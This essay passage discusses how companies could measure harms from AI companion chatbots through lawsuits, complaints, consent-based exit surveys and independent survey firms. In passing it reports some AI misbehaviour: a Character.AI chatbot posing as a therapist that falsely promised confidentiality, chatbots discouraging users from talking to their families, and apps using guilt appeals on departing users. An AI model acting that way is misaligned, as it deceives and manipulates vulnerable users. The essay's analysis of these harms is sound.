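Each kind of record selects people differently. Lawsuits over-represent severe injuries, clear documentation and families who can find a lawyer. Support groups attract people whose problems lasted long enough that they looked for others with the same experience, though members can describe in detail how a conversation went wrong over weeks. Regulators hear from people who know they can complain and believe it might help. Ines, who had one bad night, would probably appear in none of these records. Minor harms like hers could be far more common than those that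 reach a court.

Outsiders can sometimes check a reported harm by using the product themselves. Jones describes a test by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. Such a test doesn't rely on anyone's memory to show that a harm is possible, but it doesn't show how many real users received the same promise.

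These records are most useful as a source of questions. If several lawsuits describe a chatbot that discouraged people from talking to their families, a company can add a question about that to its follow-up survey and use a random sample to estimate how often it happens.

### Consent and the temptation to win people back

People who have left may not want to hear from the company again, so the fairest approach is to ask new users for permission to send them one short survey if they stop using the assistant. Some will refuse, and they may differ from those who agree. The company can treat their responses as missing and calculate bounds, as it would for anyone else who doesn't answer.

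Past promises affect how people respond. In the Character.AI case, California's attorney general argued that the company had promised users not to sell their data and that the sale would break this promise. Character.AI replied that it was not selling data to a data buyer, because the new owner would continue to run the platform. Whoever is right, people who have read about millions of private chats going to auction may hesitate to tell a chatbot company why its product hurt them.

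Information about people who have left is commercially useful, because a marketing team can use the same models that identify people who have probably left to choose whom to send a discount. Some companion apps already use guilt appeals on people who are only saying goodbye. A survey that asks why someone left and then offers a free month will get less honest answers, and it may draw back a person who had good reason to leave. Someone who quit because they were talking to a chatbot all night would be relapsing if the offer brought them back.

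To limit this, an independent survey firm could contact people who have left, pay them in cash, and pass their answers to the company without names. The firm would give the marketing team no list of participants and would delete the contact details afterwards. The company would also need to judge the project by whether it fixed the problems people reported. If it instead counts how many of them came back, it is again optimising the return rate, this time using their answers.
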